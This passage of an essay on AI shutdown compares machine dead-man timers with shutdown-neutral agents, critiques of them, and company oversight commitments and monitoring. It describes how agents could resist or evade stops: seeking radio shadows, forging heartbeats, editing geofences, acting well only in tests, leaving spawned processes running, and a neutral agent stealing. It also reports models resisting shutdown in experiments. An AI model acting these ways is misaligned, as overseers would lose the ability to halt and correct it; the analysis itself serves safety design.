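The models had trained only on choices with definite lifetimes, so questions like the one about the script were new to them. On these questions, the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after conventional fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain by doing so. These are corrected figures, which the researchers issued in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had partly driven the earlier results. The training reduced such answers but did not eliminate them, and a model answering a written question about a script is in a different position from one that could write it.

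Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In a simple grid game, an agent has two steps in which to collect coins, but can press a button for three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, so it loses more when the extra steps would bring more coins. The researchers accept this loss. They measure usefulness relative to the lifetime the agent ends up with, because an agent that reliably chose the longer lifetime would be liable to resist shutdown. The loss would be small for a haul truck, since the mine sets the length of its shift, but larger for an agent whose job includes asking for more time.

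Thornley discusses a different drawback, recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or 2 dollars by stealing, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another 100 dollars. Stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals, although the user can expect about 100 dollars from work and 3 from theft. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it so that it also avoids crime. This reply is fair for an agent in a data centre, but weaker for one on an AUV that nobody can reach until it surfaces.

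The definitions of shutdown and neutrality create two further problems when contact is lost. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a neutral robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. But a passive stop happens because no signal arrives, so under that definition it counts as an injury, like being hit by a car, and the agent may work to avoid it. Designers could address this by having the dead-man timer send the shutdown signal from inside the machine. The second problem is that a neutral agent won't use resources to break its link, but it won't use them to keep the link either if the only benefit is that a shutdown signal could get through. A rescue robot would still need a separate rule that sends it back into radio range.

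Other proposals handle loss of contact differently. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an agent the final goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. This resembles a de-energise-to-stop circuit, in which the failure itself causes the halt. The main objection, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent may manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button, though Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. An agent that wanted to stop would, however, be poorly suited to piloting a vehicle under an ice shelf. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty about human wishes with a separate shutdown instruction, and requires the agent's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about that instruction.

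### Where the comparison with a truck breaks down

A truck has no reason to resist its dead-man timer, but it is disputed whether a capable AI agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. The usual argument that it would is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so almost any agent will try to keep operating. Thorstad replies that an agent can have many goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes may be among them. A request to stop also gives the agent information about what people want. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Experiments have found that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, though clearer instructions greatly reduce this in most of them.

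Thorstad makes a good case, against claims about existential catastrophe, that the theorems need more assumptions than they state. The argument is less reassuring about a machine out of contact, because the dog drops the object when it hears the command. An agent that hears nothing gets no new information about what people want, so it must rely on its earlier estimate.

An agent can undermine a stop command without wanting to survive. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each finished trip. On a road with good radio coverage, supervisors stop it on one trip in ten, so its average reward is 0.9. On a slower road through a radio shadow, its reward is 0.95 and no stop command arrives. A robot that learns from its average reward will come to prefer the slower road. It then changes its own q through its choice of route, whereas a truck's radio fails wherever rock happens to block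 the signal.

A passive stop reverses that incentive, since a robot that halts whenever it loses contact gets little reward in the shadow. But the robot now gains from anything that keeps the timer from running out, including heartbeats that it generates itself. The authentication codes that block outside attackers can also stop the agent from forging heartbeats, as long as it can't read the secret key and the timer runs on a separate processor that it can't reprogram. A geofence needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit its map can move the boundary. An agent that can alter both a stop and its backup could cause both to fail.

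AI agents that must accept shutdown create the most difficulty for testing. A mine that trusts its trucks because its log shows 300 correct halts is assuming that the next loss of contact will be like the others. A relay behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might behave as its programmers wish only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. If an agent can distinguish a test from an emergency, 300 correct halts are evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Using an independent device to halt the machine avoids this problem, because engineers are then testing the device rather than the agent.

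Stopping an agent may also require stopping what it has started. An agent can launch other programs, rent a cloud server or give orders to other machines, and these may keep running after it halts. The shutdown procedure therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started, and the agent shouldn't be the only one keeping that list.

Some arguments that agents will resist shutdown are weaker than they seem. One model treats every goal that fits an agent's training as equally likely, so the training doesn't limit what the agent might do in new situations. On that assumption, the agent will probably avoid shutdown, because most of those goals favour staying in operation. Thorstad answers that trained models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. That seems right, but only if the training covered something similar. Developers of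 an agent for a mine or a seabed robot should therefore train it on lost links, late commands and contradictory orders as well as clear requests to stop.

### What AI companies have committed to

AI companies use two kinds of safeguard. They can shut down the computers a model runs on, and they train the model to accept being stopped.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is an active stop that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Thirty-five seconds would be far too long for a truck, which travels almost 490 metres in that time at 50 km/h. In the same time, an AI agent that issues two commands a second can issue 70 more, and 1,000 such agents can issue 70,000 between them. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to notice a problem before the halt order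 is given.

OpenAI has partly automated the detection of suspicious behavior in its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, while other programs track its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The monitoring covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the newer Astra model. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

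CPO Magazine reports that the process has to stop if a human investigator can't establish within a set time that an alert is false. This works as a dead-man timer on the reviewer. The process halts if the reviewer is asleep, overloaded or unsure and doesn't respond, so nobody has to be certain of a danger before it stops. As in a mine, the rule will last only if false alarms are rare enough that staff don't start clearing them without looking.

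Microsoft and Anthropic have published commitments of the other kind. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

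Anthropic already uses its constitution to train Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains that when aims conflict, the model should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Its stated reason is that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Soares and colleagues hoped for something similar, an agent that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but they wanted a formal guarantee, which training on a written document can't provide.

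A rule against undermining oversight tells a model how to respond to a stop command, but doesn't cover what to do when contact is lost. An agent that keeps working after losing contact hasn't resisted anyone, so it hasn't broken the rule. For a model running on an AUV or a tractor, someone still has to build the lost-contact behaviour into a device outside the model.
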